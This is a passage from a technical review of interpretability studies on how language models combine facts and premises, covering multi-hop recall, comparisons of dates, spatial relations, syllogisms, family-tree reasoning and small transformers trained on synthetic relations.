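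They analysed the 12 tasks for which Llama 3 3B solved at least ten examples after getting every step right. In 82% of these examples, the intermediate answer scored either at least 0.5, meaning it was among the top two predictions at some layer, or below 0.1. Nearly all the Spanish opposites scored at least 0.5, with "authentic" appearing before the answer "auténtico". Nearly all the films scored below 0.1, with no sign of "Scorsese" before the answer "1942". Adding 100 and then doubling produced the whole range of scores.

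Khandelwal and Pavlick call the first route compositional and the second direct. Across tasks, the route was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22, where 1 would mean that one determines the other). The intermediate answer also appeared on many examples that the model got wrong, so retrieving it does not guarantee a correct final answer. Nor does a correct final answer show that the model retrieved the intermediate one.

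The output head can miss an intermediate answer whose form isn't close to the one used for output, so Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the analysis with a version of Patchscopes and got similar results. They also took the state in which the intermediate answer was clearest from a task that gives opposites in German, and inserted it into the Spanish version of the task while the model processed a different word. For example, the state might come from "philosophical", for which the intermediate answer is "practical", and be inserted while the model processed "bogus". On average, this made the Spanish word for the inserted opposite more likely, so the later layers do use the intermediate answer. The probability of the corresponding German word rose by a similar amount, which suggests that the state also carried the target language or the finished German answer.

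The evidence is less clear for the arithmetic tasks. Moving a state from "add 10, then double" to "add 100, then double" mainly made the first task's final answer more likely. The state may have contained only that answer, even where the intermediate number was readable.

### Does the direct route use a linear map?

To explain the choice of route, Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether a task fits the addition formula:

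o = x + b

Here x is the average of the question's token embeddings before any layer has processed them, and o is the output head's vector for the first token of the final answer. They fitted the constant b to 100 examples and measured the cosine between predicted and actual answer vectors on the remaining examples.

The better this formula fitted a task, the less the intermediate answer appeared in the model. The correlation was strong in all five models tested (three versions of Llama 3 and two of OLMo 2), with an average r² of 0.66. With a full linear map in place of the shift, the average was 0.53, ranging from 0.28 in Llama 3 8B to 0.75 in OLMo 2 7B. The direct route is therefore associated more reliably with addition than with linear maps in general.

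The correlation also calls for caution because it rests on about a dozen tasks per model and falls to 0.30 in Llama 3 3B when the intermediate answer is measured with Patchscopes. For tasks that end in a birth year, a high cosine may mean only that b points towards years in general. Consistent with this, a shift's fit to the second step alone predicted the route nearly as well (r² = 0.51), while its fit to the first step predicted almost nothing (r² = 0.02). These correlations do not show that the model computes the answer by adding b.

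The direct route matters for the common claim about geography because it lets a model answer correctly without combining facts. A model could learn "Mount Rainier National Park" and "Washington, D.C." as a pair, or guess the capital from a general association with America, without using its knowledge of the United States. *Composition Collapse*, a study of date questions discussed below, reports that Yang and colleagues removed such shortcuts from their two-hop questions in 2025 and found that success depended heavily on the type of entity.

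### When the answer arrives but the model cannot use it

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (August 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues separated timing from reuse in small models trained from scratch. Their main model had eight layers and learned 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. It learned every fact individually, but the researchers kept 5% of the facts out of the 273,600 two-hop questions in its training data.

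On new two-hop questions, the model's accuracy depended on whether the second fact had appeared in two-hop training questions. If both facts had appeared in them, the model eventually answered perfectly. If only the first fact had been held out, accuracy also rose, but later in training. If the second fact had been held out, accuracy stayed near chance, even though the model could state that fact on its own.

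Part of the explanation is that the model has to learn one consistent state for each entity. After layer 5, the bridge entity was readable at the first relation's position. Zhang and colleagues replaced the state there with a state for the same entity derived from a different fact. In our example, they would replace the "United States" derived from Mount Rainier with the one derived from the Grand Canyon. Early in training, the model usually failed after this swap. As the swap began to work, accuracy on new questions also rose, first for questions using ordinary facts and later for those with reserved facts in the first hop.

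Unstable entity representations therefore explain why generalisation takes so long, but not the remaining failure. By the end of training, the model represented the bridge entity consistently but still could not apply a reserved fact to it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this failure to the upper layers. When the model answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers retrieve the answer and the upper layers only convert it for output. A linear map from layer 5 to the last layer reproduced this conversion almost perfectly. In a two-hop question, the upper layers must also retrieve the second fact, which they had never learned to do for the reserved facts.

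The bridge entity's state was also in a form unsuited to the lower layers. Its cosine similarity to the state that the entity's own input token produced after layer 1 was about 0. Copying it to an earlier layer would make it available early enough, but in a form those layers had not learned to use.

The researchers then had the model run through the same four layers twice, so that the output of the first pass became the input to the layers that held the facts. The cosine rose to 0.81. Accuracy reached 97% when only the second fact was reserved and 84% when both were. For real facts from Wikidata, the figures were 79% and 66%. Training the upper layers on the reserved facts, presented as hidden states, also helped.

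This is good evidence for a reuse failure in small models. Pretrained models may be less prone to it. Back-patching sometimes works in them, which would be impossible if their late and early states were wholly incompatible. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that models with 97% accuracy on single facts still failed to join them for people who had never appeared in such combinations during training.

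### Comparing known dates

Many questions join facts without using one answer to look up another. To decide whether the telephone came before powered flight, a model must compare two dates, which it can retrieve in parallel. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested such questions about two to eleven events. To exclude storage failures, they counted a question only if the model gave every date correctly across several wordings and answered each component question correctly by itself.

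Checking several wordings removed 15% to 44% of the questions that had passed the usual single check, but lowered the failure rate by only 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points. Unreliable knowledge therefore accounts for less of the failure rate than one might expect from the number of questions it affects.

Three models that gave similarly reliable dates differed widely on easy pairs, those with dates more than 50 years apart. Qwen3-8B made no errors, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed on 12% and DeepHermes-3 on 47%. These rates come from at most 25 questions per model. On a larger set of 360 short questions, DeepHermes-3 failed on 16% and Qwen3-8B again made no errors, so the contrast is real but probably smaller than the first test suggests.

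Qwen3's failure rate rose from 57% with about four events to 92% with about eight. It also depended on the type of question. With four events, Qwen3 failed on 93% of questions that required it to rank them all, but on 38% of those that asked which event came after a given one. Chance may account for some of this difference, since four events have 24 possible orders. In a check of 225 answers, the AI judge accepted only 57% of those that a human considered correct, so the scoring also exaggerates failure.

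The models could write one to four sentences before answering, so these are not single-pass results. When Qwen3 could write up to about 16,000 tokens of reasoning, its failure rate fell to 29% for four events and 23% for eight. The same weights hold the same dates in both conditions, so much of the difficulty comes from how much the model can work out before it answers.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

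Yu and colleagues also put invented facts into the prompt, which removes the need to recall anything. They tested only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 33 questions of each type:

| Type of chain | Whole question right | Questions with all parts right | Of these, whole question scored wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places, eastward | 97% | 12 | 11 |
| Places, northward | 94% | 6 | 5 |
| Kinship, father's line | 79% | 9 | 6 |
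| Kinship, mother's line | 73% | 8 | 5 |
| Numerical steps | 0% | 1 | 1 |

The columns contradict each other, which weakens the first column's apparent support for the view that spatial relations compose and arithmetic doesn't. A score of 97% on 33 questions means one wrong answer, but the last column shows 11 for the same chains. The last column also adds up to 28 failures out of 36, while the total given is 32. The 89% failure rate that Yu and colleagues derive from that total is therefore unreliable, and it is the basis for their claim that composition fails even when the model is given the facts.

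If the first column is right, this model chains spatial facts from a prompt very well and family relations fairly well. The zero for numerical chains is harder to interpret, because in 32 of the 33 cases the model got at least one component question wrong and so didn't have all the correct answers it needed to join.

Other models do much worse with very simple chains in a prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt gives three people's birth years, says that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asks when one of the second three was born. No model in the experiment reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing, including transformers with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. The difficulty was in following the link from one person to the other, since the prompt was short and contained every fact needed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct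 may have done better partly because it had further training after pretraining and could usually write a few sentences before answering.

### West of and far from

Geographical facts can also combine by conjunction, as in "Prescot is west of and far from Todmorden". Each relation can be judged without the other, since both concern the same two places. Conjunction is an easy logical operation because "and" requires only a threshold on a sum. In *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026) tested such combinations in one Llama model, two Mistral models and four Qwen models, with between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters.

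Their questions concern electoral wards in English metropolitan districts. The relations are the four compass directions, "close to" and "far from", and whether one place lies within or borders another. They computed the correct answers from maps. A place counts as west of another if it falls in the 90-degree sector centred on due west, and as far from it if the two are more than 47.76 km apart, the average distance for all pairs.

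The models got moderate scores on multiple-choice questions but were inconsistent on yes-or-no questions. To count as consistent, a model had to answer both a question and its opposite correctly, for example by answering yes to whether Prescot is west of Todmorden and no to whether it is east. A model that always answers yes would get half of these questions right and have a consistency of zero.

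The hidden states gave more evidence of composition than the answers did. In most of the models, the state for a combined relation pointed in a similar direction to the sum of the states for its parts. Only the Mistral models lacked this pattern, and they also did worse on other tests of how well the representations generalise. Radouane and colleagues conclude that compositional structure is a key factor in success. But the study covered only seven models from three families, so other differences between Mistral and the rest could explain the correlation.

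A model can evidently represent "west of" and "far from" as separable parts and still answer unreliably because it doesn't know where two small wards are. Missing knowledge doesn't fully explain the errors, though. Supplying measurements in the question did not improve the answers, even when the question also stated the distance that counts as far, so that the model only had to compare two numbers. The main difficulty in these questions is connecting a geographical word to a numerical rule, so classing them as geography does little to predict whether a model will answer them correctly.

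### Predicting failures from angles

*Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the angles between the vectors for single concepts to predict which combinations a model will get wrong even though it has learned the parts. A model has to represent more features than its hidden states have dimensions, so the feature vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other, and features whose vectors point in similar directions can interfere.

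Suppose that a hidden state contains two features with strengths z_1 and z_2, along unit vectors a_1 and a_2 at an angle θ:

h = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2

Reading off the first feature along its own direction gives

a_1 · h = z_1 + z_2 cos θ

If both strengths are 1, the reading should be 1, but it is 1.1 for a cosine of 0.1 and 1.8 for a cosine of 0.8. A better read-out can remove this error by subtracting the part of a_1 that lies along a_2, but this multiplies any noise along the reading direction by 1/sin θ, which is 1.67 for a cosine of 0.8. Lu, Zhang and colleagues therefore expect interference to cause mistakes in real models, even though an ideal decoder could avoid them.

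Their measure is the average absolute cosine between the feature with the most interference and the other features relevant to a combination. They estimate the feature vectors from the model's hidden states on inputs that contain one concept at a time. They first subtract the average state for each type of prompt, because otherwise the angles between vectors mostly reflect differences between prompt types.

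One study first trained small transformers on SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump left twice". The models saw between 4% and 80% of the possible commands, but all trained on the same total number of examples. Models that saw a wider variety of commands represented the concepts in directions closer to right angles to each other, and each model was more likely to get a command right when there was less interference between the command's concepts. In pretrained language models, the study reports that the angle between the states for two single-hop questions predicts whether the model can answer the two-hop question that joins them. The angle between the representations of a fact and a language also predicts whether the model can recall that fact in that language.

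The method ranks combinations without running the model on each one, although the researchers use a 10% validation set to choose the layer. The meaning of the angle is less certain. Training on many combinations of concepts may lead a model both to separate the concepts well and to join them correctly. Researchers could test whether interference causes the failures by moving two concepts apart in a trained model and leaving everything else unchanged.

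## Drawing logical conclusions from stated premises

When a prompt states all the premises, a model doesn't have to recall anything about the world to draw a conclusion. From "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has daughter Carol", it should be able to infer that Carol is Alice's granddaughter. To do this, it has to represent which person has which role in each premise, find the premises that matter for the question and apply a rule to them. There is good evidence that models represent some premises as separable parts, as they do with the two numbers in a sum, but weaker evidence that they apply logical rules in a general form.

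### Names and places in a family tree

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave 11 open models two statements about three people or things, then asked about relationships the statements imply. The 14 kinds of problem fell into four groups: family trees, orderings such as who is older, positive and negative interactions such as those in biological networks, and equivalences. Models with more than about ten billion parameters solved most kinds reliably without worked examples. They did as well with random three-letter strings as with ordinary names.

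A model might store "Alice has daughter Beth" in the way it stores facts from training, by adding "has mother Alice" to the hidden state at "Beth". Alternatively, it might represent the family without names and attach a name to each place in it. To find out which, Qin and colleagues moved states between two prompts:

- Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol.
- Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona.

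In every layer, they replaced the states at the first "Beth" with those at the first "Eve". If Eve's states contained "has mother Daisy", the model should have named Daisy as Eve's mother, but it named Alice. It also treated Carol as Eve's daughter, although the second sentence still had Beth's states. Eve had therefore taken Beth's place in the whole family, not only in the first sentence. The result was similar for every kind of problem and model, as long as the model could solve the original problem.

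Next, they tested whether name and place combine by addition:

h(name, place) = u_name + v_place

If they do, subtracting Daisy's state in the second place from her state in the first cancels her name and leaves only v_1 − v_2.

The researchers calculated this difference from two prompts that put the same name in different positions. In a prompt with other names, they subtracted it from the model's states for the person in the first position and added it to those for the person in the second. The model answered as if the two people had swapped positions. This worked in most of the 14 settings and most of the models, so the result is slightly less general than the first.

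Any interaction between name and place must therefore usually be too small to change the model's answers, though the swap test doesn't measure its size. This is compatible with the large interaction Zhou found in lists of facts, because Zhou changed the person and the relation in a question, while Qin and colleagues changed a name and its place in the premises. Both results suggest that models give each stated item or fact a kind of address that doesn't depend on its name.

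### When the model works out the granddaughter

The swap test concerns whether a model combines the premises as it reads or only when a question requires it. If it combines them as it reads, its states at "Carol" already place her two generations below Alice. Otherwise, those states store only the link from Beth to Carol.

To distinguish these possibilities, Qin and colleagues used a second prompt in which Alice has mother Beth and Beth has daughter Carol, so Carol is Alice's sister. They copied the states for "has daughter Carol" from this prompt into the original one. If those states encoded Carol's relationship to Alice, the model should call Carol her sister. It generally still gave the relationships from the original prompt, so it seems to store the links separately and combine them later.

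There were exceptions, mostly in family trees. In some conditions, the answers shifted towards those for the second prompt and occasionally matched them closely. Qin and colleagues don't know why this happens for only some questions, but suggest it may reflect patterns in the training data.

They also traced how a model gets from a name to a place and back. Each earlier token has a key, which determines whether an attention head selects it, and a value, which the head copies. To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", the model would use Beth's name to find her place, then find her mother's place and retrieve the name there. It should therefore need names in the keys of early layers and in the values of later ones. The models still answered correctly when the researchers averaged out the names everywhere else, but failed when the arrangement was reversed.

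The researchers could edit a few of these values so that a model answered that Beth's mother was Daisy but still answered that Alice's daughter was Beth. Nothing in the stored premises keeps the two answers consistent. Qin and colleagues compare the whole procedure to a classical symbol-processing machine but stress that this description is approximate.

### Above and to the left

Two spatial relations can also hold at once, as when a cup is above a table and to its left. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model's vector for "above and left" is the sum of its vectors for "above" and "left". They gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model short sentences about 61 objects and averaged its hidden states for each relation.

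The sum matches the actual vector's direction poorly in the model's full space but closely when that space is reduced to two dimensions. In the full space, the cosine between the two vectors was 0.41. The squared cosine is 0.17, so even after rescaling, the sum accounts for only about a sixth of the actual vector's squared length. The researchers then reduced the space to the two dimensions in which the spatial relations differ most, where the cosine was 0.9999. For the four diagonal directions, the cosine averaged 0.40 in the full space and 0.99 in the plane.

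Two vectors can more easily point the same way in a plane, but an average error of 6 degrees across four diagonals is still much better than chance. The two vectors for "above and left" differ in length even in the plane. The model's states therefore contain a small additive map of directions, along with a lot of other information that isn't additive.

The map affects what the model says. Tehenan and colleagues added the vector for one direction to the hidden state and asked the model where the object was. Out of 100 cases for each direction, the model gave the intended answer in all 100 for "above", "below" and "left", 79 for "right", 62 for "in front" and 5 for "behind". They suspect that "in front of" is harder because it takes several tokens, but this doesn't explain why "behind" did even worse. They steered only with single directions, so we don't know whether adding the vectors for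 "above" and "left" would make the model answer "above and left".

### From the rule to the fact

Many logical problems require the model to select the relevant premises as well as represent them. *A Implies B* (2024) studies problems with two rules and three facts. For example, the rules might be "P or Q implies R" and "S implies T", and the facts might be that P is true, Q is false and S is true. To determine whether R is true, the model has to ignore the second rule and the fact about S. After four or six worked examples, the model answers with a short proof that starts with the relevant fact, "P is true".

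In Gemma-2-9B, the first word of the proof depends on four groups of attention heads, which work in this order:

1. **Locating the rule.** At the letter R in the question, a head in layer 19 puts more than 85% of its attention on the R at the end of "P or Q implies R". This brings information about the rule to the question.
2. **Moving the rule.** A head in layer 23 copies this information to the last token of the prompt, a colon.
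3. **Fetching the fact.** From the colon, a head in layer 26 puts about 60% of its attention on the sentence "P is true".
4. **Choosing the answer.** A head in layer 30 puts about 80% of its attention on the letter P in that sentence, and the model writes "P".

The model then writes the rest of the proof one token at a time, including the rule and the conclusion that R is true. As it writes, it reuses the heads that locate the rule and choose the answer.

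To test whether these heads were enough, the researchers let 13 of them process the original prompt normally and fixed all the other heads to their activity on a prompt that asked about T instead of R. The model still favoured P over S by 94% of the usual margin. When they also fixed the fact-fetching heads, only 17% of the margin remained. Without any one of the other three groups, the model favoured S. The perceptrons after the first layer had little effect.

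This is strong evidence for separate steps, but most of the steps are search. The analysis covers the choice of the first word, which comes before the model writes the truth value of R. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B also had only the "or" version to solve, so they could choose the first word by finding whichever of P and Q is true. When they got a problem wrong, they always started with the wrong fact. As in Peng and colleagues' theorem about a single layer, the hard part is finding the right item. The logical operation is easier because "or" needs only a threshold on a sum, unlike exclusive-or.

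The larger Gemma-2-27B had to handle both "and" and "or", and gave a correct proof and answer in 86% of cases. It had additional heads that attend to these two words. Swapping "and" for "or" in the prompt changed the activity of these heads in a way that strongly affected the answer. These heads are the closest thing in the study to a reusable component for a logical relation, although the researchers analysed this model less fully.

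*A Implies B* also reports that three-layer transformers trained only on this task solved it almost perfectly without such a clear division of labour. They began computing the answer before they processed the question, and mixed processing the facts with writing the proof. A model therefore doesn't need separable steps to be accurate on a narrow logical task, and the pretrained models that had them made more mistakes.

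### Syllogisms and negation

The premises "All A are B" and "All B are C" imply that all A are C. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) examined how GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model, completes "Therefore, all A are" after such premises. They counted the answer as correct if the model gave C a higher probability than B.

The model initially favors the wrong answer, B, because some attention heads find the earlier phrase "A are B" and promote B. Other heads detect that B has appeared twice, and a head in layer 11 uses this to reduce B's score. Later heads copy C to the end of the prompt, and C's score overtakes B's. The researchers call this error correction and note that it differs from how a human expert would apply a rule of inference.

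A model can suppress a repeated word without checking whether an argument is valid. Given the premises "All A are B" and "All C are B", a model that only suppressed the repeated term would answer C, even though the premises don't imply that all A are C. For example, all dogs and all cats are mammals, but dogs aren't cats. Kim and colleagues report accuracy only for valid forms, so their scores can't show whether the model would reject this invalid one.

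Of the 15 forms of syllogism that are valid without further assumptions, GPT-2 Medium scored above 60% on four, all of them affirmative. Its best score on a form with a negative premise was 59%. On the four affirmative forms, the attention heads identified earlier were both necessary and sufficient for the model's performance.

However, many of the negative forms also arrange the terms differently. For example, in "All C are B" and "No A are B", which imply that no A are C, the repeated term comes last in both premises. The four forms with this arrangement scored between 4% and 24%. To separate the effect of negation, we can compare forms that differ only in whether the premise linking B and C is affirmative or negative, with a matching change in the conclusion:

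| Premise linking A and B | Premise linking B and C | Affirmative | Negative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All A are B | All B are C / No B are C | 67% | 59% | 8 points |
| Some A are B | All B are C / No B are C | 43% | 18% | 25 points |
| Some B are A | All B are C / No B are C | 84% | 53% | 31 points |

Negation lowers accuracy on each of these forms, but by different amounts. Even without negation, accuracy depends on the quantifier and on the order of A and B. If the model had one component for "no" and one for each way of linking the terms, and they contributed separately to its accuracy, we would expect negation to lower accuracy by more similar amounts. But these scores come from one old model, and accuracy, like probability, need not be additive even where a model's internal states are. More recent small models do much better on the basic affirmative form, with 100% for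 Llama-3.2-1B and both Qwen2.5 models, but Kim and colleagues don't report how those models handle negation.

### When the premises are false

An argument can be valid even if its premises are false. "All pilots are people" and "All people are blond" imply that all pilots are blond. To draw this conclusion, a model has to use the form of the argument and ignore its stored information about hair color.

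In GPT-2 Medium, the attention heads found using arguments with letters were enough to restore normal performance on arguments with true premises, but not on those with false ones. Removing these heads reduced performance on both. Kim and colleagues also replaced the subject of the argument with an unrelated one, which should not affect whether the model prefers C to B. This change had almost no effect on average when the arguments used letters, but it considerably reduced the model's preference for the right answer when they used words. The effect with words varied widely between examples.

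They conclude that other heads bring in world knowledge and interfere with the inference. But false premises affect accuracy differently across models. Llama-3.2-1B scored 81% with true premises and 70% with false ones, and Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 99% and 90%. Two Pythia models did better with false premises, by 11 and 12 points. A difference in accuracy is therefore not enough to show how knowledge affects the mechanism.

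### A small elephant is not a small animal

Taxonomic inferences seem easy because members of a category also belong to any broader category that contains it, so an elephant is an animal. An adjective applied to the narrower category only sometimes carries over to the broader one. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal.

The reason is that "small" compares a thing with others of its kind. Suppose that a thing counts as a small N if its weight w is below some threshold t_N for that kind:

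small N: w < t_N

A 2,500-kilogram elephant is small for an elephant but far too heavy to count as a small animal. Calling something a "small elephant" therefore does not imply that it is a "small animal", even though the same fixed rule covers both phrases, with one component for the adjective and one for the noun. The inference fails because changing the noun changes the threshold for "small". Replacing "red car" with "red vehicle" is safe because the condition for "red" is roughly the same for cars and vehicles.

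A model with a perfect decoder for "is a kind of" could still draw the wrong conclusion if it doesn't distinguish the adjectives whose meaning depends on the noun. Negation causes a related problem because it reverses the direction of the inference. Since every elephant is an animal, anything that isn't an animal isn't an elephant, but something that isn't an elephant may still be an animal.

In *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested such inferences in 12 models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, from the LLaMA-2, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2 families. On PLANE, a set of questions of the "small elephant" type, the models' F1 scores ranged from 33 to 43 out of 100. Five models scored exactly 33.33, which a model would get by giving the same answer to every question if the correct answers were split evenly between yes and no. These five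 may therefore not have been distinguishing between the adjectives at all.

Yet linear probes trained on the same models' hidden states predicted the correct answers better than chance. Larger or instruction-tuned versions did not consistently answer better, and their probe results were similar. Dhar and colleagues conclude that models often fail to use the compositional information they encode.

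Their evidence for the first part is limited. The probe learned from labelled examples, so it could have learned only which adjectives usually allow the inference, without finding a general representation of "small" that combines with any noun. The researchers also didn't intervene on the hidden states, so they can't say whether the models use this information. The low scores come from models much less capable than those of 2026, so they are better evidence of the gap between probes and answers than of what current systems can do.

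### A place in an order or a chain of rules

Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, distinguish two ways to tell that one thing is larger than another without having compared them. The geometric method uses a rough idea of the size of each, which is how we know that a windmill is larger than a toaster. The algebraic method uses stated relations. If we learn that Ana is taller than Ben, Ben is taller than Cleo and Cleo is taller than Dan, we have to follow the chain to conclude that Ana is taller than Dan.

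The geometric method only has to give each item a position and check which position is higher, so each item contributes separately. The algebraic method has to find the next premise at each step and apply the rule that if x is taller than y and y is taller than z, then x is taller than z.

The two methods should produce different errors. Suppose that positions are one unit apart and we know each with a random error whose standard deviation is also one unit. The chance of ordering two items correctly then rises with the distance d between them. If we instead follow a chain and get each step right with probability 0.95, the chance of getting every step right is 0.95^d, which falls:

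| Distance | Comparing positions | Following the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 95% |
| 3 | 98% | 86% |
| 6 | over 99% | 74% |

Russin and colleagues found both patterns in people. Forty participants learned the order of seven items from feedback. When they compared these items from memory, they were more accurate for items farther apart in the order. When they saw new items with the premises on the screen, they were less accurate and slower for items farther apart.

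Language models showed a similar contrast when asked about familiar orders, such as countries by population, and about invented people whose heights the prompt compared in pairs. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy rose with the distance between two items in a familiar order but fell with the distance between two invented people in the height order. When the models could write out their reasoning, 18 of 19 also used more tokens for invented people who were further apart in that order.

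This supports the distinction, but distance effects are indirect evidence about what happens inside a model. Russin and colleagues note that earlier studies found that accuracy rose with distance even when the premises were in the prompt. They also intervened on small transformers they had trained, and report that the geometric method depends on how the network arranges the items' representations, while the algebraic method depends on selective attention.

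Qin and colleagues' results are consistent with this account. Their models mostly stored separate links and combined them when asked a question, as the algebraic method requires. In some family trees, Carol's states seemed to contain her position relative to Alice, which looks more like the geometric method. A model may have learned some of these positions in training, from text about many families.

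The two methods can also conflict, which may explain the effects of false premises. Russin and colleagues trained small transformers on problems in which one order was very common, then gave them premises that reversed it. When the networks had to answer directly, they mostly followed the familiar order and did worse than chance on any pair that wasn't adjacent. When they could write intermediate steps, they increasingly followed the premises, and more distant pairs needed more steps. So a model can apply a rule correctly to new items but fail to apply it to familiar ones, because it already has another way to answer.

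### The formula and the person

The phrase "Amber's parent's friend" has a structure, friend(parent(amber)), and refers to a particular person. One can write the formula without knowing who that person is. In *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026) tested both writing the formula and identifying the person. They used the Personal Relation Task, in which the prompt lists the friends, enemies, parents and children of six people. Five models, including GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, were given phrases with two to five relations. They wrote the right formula in 95.0% of cases and identified the right person in 79.8%. The 32 human participants, who had only phrases with two relations, did better at identifying people (82.8%) than at formulas (71.1%).

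In half of the questions, the answer had to use arbitrary symbols, such as h for Amber and x for "friend". We can work out most of the separate scores from the averages that Evelo and colleagues report:

| | Formula | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Models, ordinary words | 97% | 94% |
| Models, arbitrary symbols | 93% | 66% |
| People, ordinary words | 89% | 84% |
| People, arbitrary symbols | 53% | 82% |

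With ordinary words, the models found the person almost as often as they wrote the formula. Nearly all of the gap between the two tasks comes from the questions with symbols, where the models had to follow the relationships and also keep track of an unfamiliar code. People didn't have this trouble when finding the person, but they found it hard to write formulas in symbols.

Evelo and colleagues suggest that models are worse at finding the person because they learn from text without contact with the things it describes. The scores with ordinary words make this less convincing as a general explanation. A model can also easily produce the English formula without understanding the relationships, since it only has to rearrange the words and add brackets. To find the person, it has to look up one relationship, use the result to look up the next, and so on.

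The formula describes the problem in terms of its parts, like a role-filler code, and finding the person is the computation that the description calls for. The models could write out their steps in both tasks, so these scores don't measure what the models can do in a single pass. Longer phrases were harder on average, but the size of the effect varied by model. As the number of relations rose from two to five, Llama-3.3-70B's score across both tasks fell from 88% to 69%, while a version of Qwen2.5-32B with extra reasoning training fell only from 92% to 89%. The ordinary Qwen2.5-32B fell from 92% to 77% and had a larger gap between its scores for writing the formula and finding the person.

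## Training small models on known relations and on multiplication

Nobody can list everything that a pretrained model's training data contains about a country or a family, so when the model fails to combine two facts, it is hard to tell whether the data contained too little evidence, training settled on a poor solution, or the network was too small. Researchers can separate these explanations by training small models from scratch on data they generate themselves.

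### Facts in reverse

A model that has learned "A is the parent of B" often can't infer "B is the child of A". This failure is called the reversal curse. *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studies it using 1,000 synthetic families of ten people, with eight relations: husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister. For half of the families, the training data included all 36 facts about each family. For the other half, it left out the 12 facts about fathers and mothers, which follow from the rest. For example, if Emily's son is Jacob, then Jacob's mother is Emily.

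The researchers trained 27 transformers with 206 million parameters each. The models differed only in their random seed and in weight decay, a setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step, which discourages solutions that need large weights. Every model learned its training facts perfectly. With weight decay below 1, accuracy on the withheld facts was consistently low. With stronger weight decay, some models reached nearly 100% and others still failed. Since all the models had the same facts and the same number of parameters, neither missing data nor lack of capacity can explain why some failed.

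The researchers then compared a model that got over 98% of the withheld facts right with one that got less than 40%. (Each family has three fathers and three mothers, so a model that knew only the family would score about 33%.) They tried to find each relation in the hidden states in three ways: as a constant vector to add, as a linear decoder computed from derivatives, and as a matrix M_r that scores pairs of people:

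score = sᵀ M_r o

Here s and o are the two people's hidden states in the same layer, and the score should be 1 if the relation holds and 0 if it doesn't. This form is called bilinear because it is linear in each state when the other is fixed. In layers 6 to 9 of the successful model, the bilinear probe's accuracy peaked above 95%, while the other two probes stayed near or below 33%. In the other model, all three probes did poorly.

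Addition worked only for husbands and wives. It can't work for fathers, because siblings share a father, just as Brazil and Portugal share a language. But the brother and sister relations are also one-to-one in these families, and addition failed for them too.

The bilinear form is closely related to the linear decoders that Kim and colleagues contrast it with. If we rewrite the score as (M_rᵀ s) · o, the matrix turns the first person's state into a vector, and the probe picks the person whose state best matches it. This is a linear decoder without a constant, except that it gives a person's state in the same layer instead of a vector ready for the output head. The two probes were also trained differently. The matrices M_r came from a regression on 1,250 people, while the linear decoders came from derivatives at ten examples, a method that misses some linear maps in pretrained models. Using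 more examples didn't improve the derivatives here, but the comparison still doesn't rule out linear decoding in general.

Because these matrices connect states of the same kind, one can reverse and chain them. Exchanging s and o in the formula transposes the matrix, so the transposed matrix for "husband" should map a husband to his wife. Multiplying the matrices for "mother" and "husband" should give a matrix for "father". Both kinds of test worked in the middle layers of the successful model and failed in the other model.

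The researchers also changed a stored fact, the identity of one woman's husband, by adjusting the weights of a single layer. Models with and without a bilinear structure learned the new fact. Those with the structure usually changed related facts too, such as who the children's father was, while the others almost never did. Across models, the accuracy of the bilinear probe predicted how well an edit spread to related facts (R² = 0.94). This is a correlation, and stronger weight decay could have improved both.

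### Two models that add

Addition did appear in a smaller experiment on analogies. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on two sets of ten invented entities. The same relations hold within each set, as if two companies had the same organisation chart. The model also learned 90% of the pairs of corresponding entities across the two sets, and had to work out the other 10% from the relations.

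The model first memorised its training facts, then answered new two-step questions, and only later found the missing counterparts. By then the vectors for the two sets had become aligned, so that adding one vector f to any entity led to its counterpart:

e_counterpart ≈ e + f

We expect addition to work here because the correspondence is one-to-one and the two sets have the same structure. Minegishi and colleagues report similar signs of alignment across the layers of pretrained models given examples in the prompt.

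The tests are quite small, because in the default setting 10% of ten pairs is a single pair. The model may also be able to answer the two-step questions without finding the entity in between. Each set has 90 ordered pairs of entities, and there are 10,000 possible relation labels, so nearly every label used in a set belongs to only one pair there. The model could therefore answer from the second relation and the first entity's set.

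The training settings affected whether and when the analogies appeared. Weight decay of 0.01 or 0.1 made them appear sooner, but a value of 1 prevented them. Kim and colleagues' models, in contrast, needed a value of at least 1. Vectors of 64 numbers almost never worked, 128 and 256 worked more often, and 512 made learning harder again. Deeper models sometimes did worse, but the researchers think this may only be because the learning rate was unsuitable.

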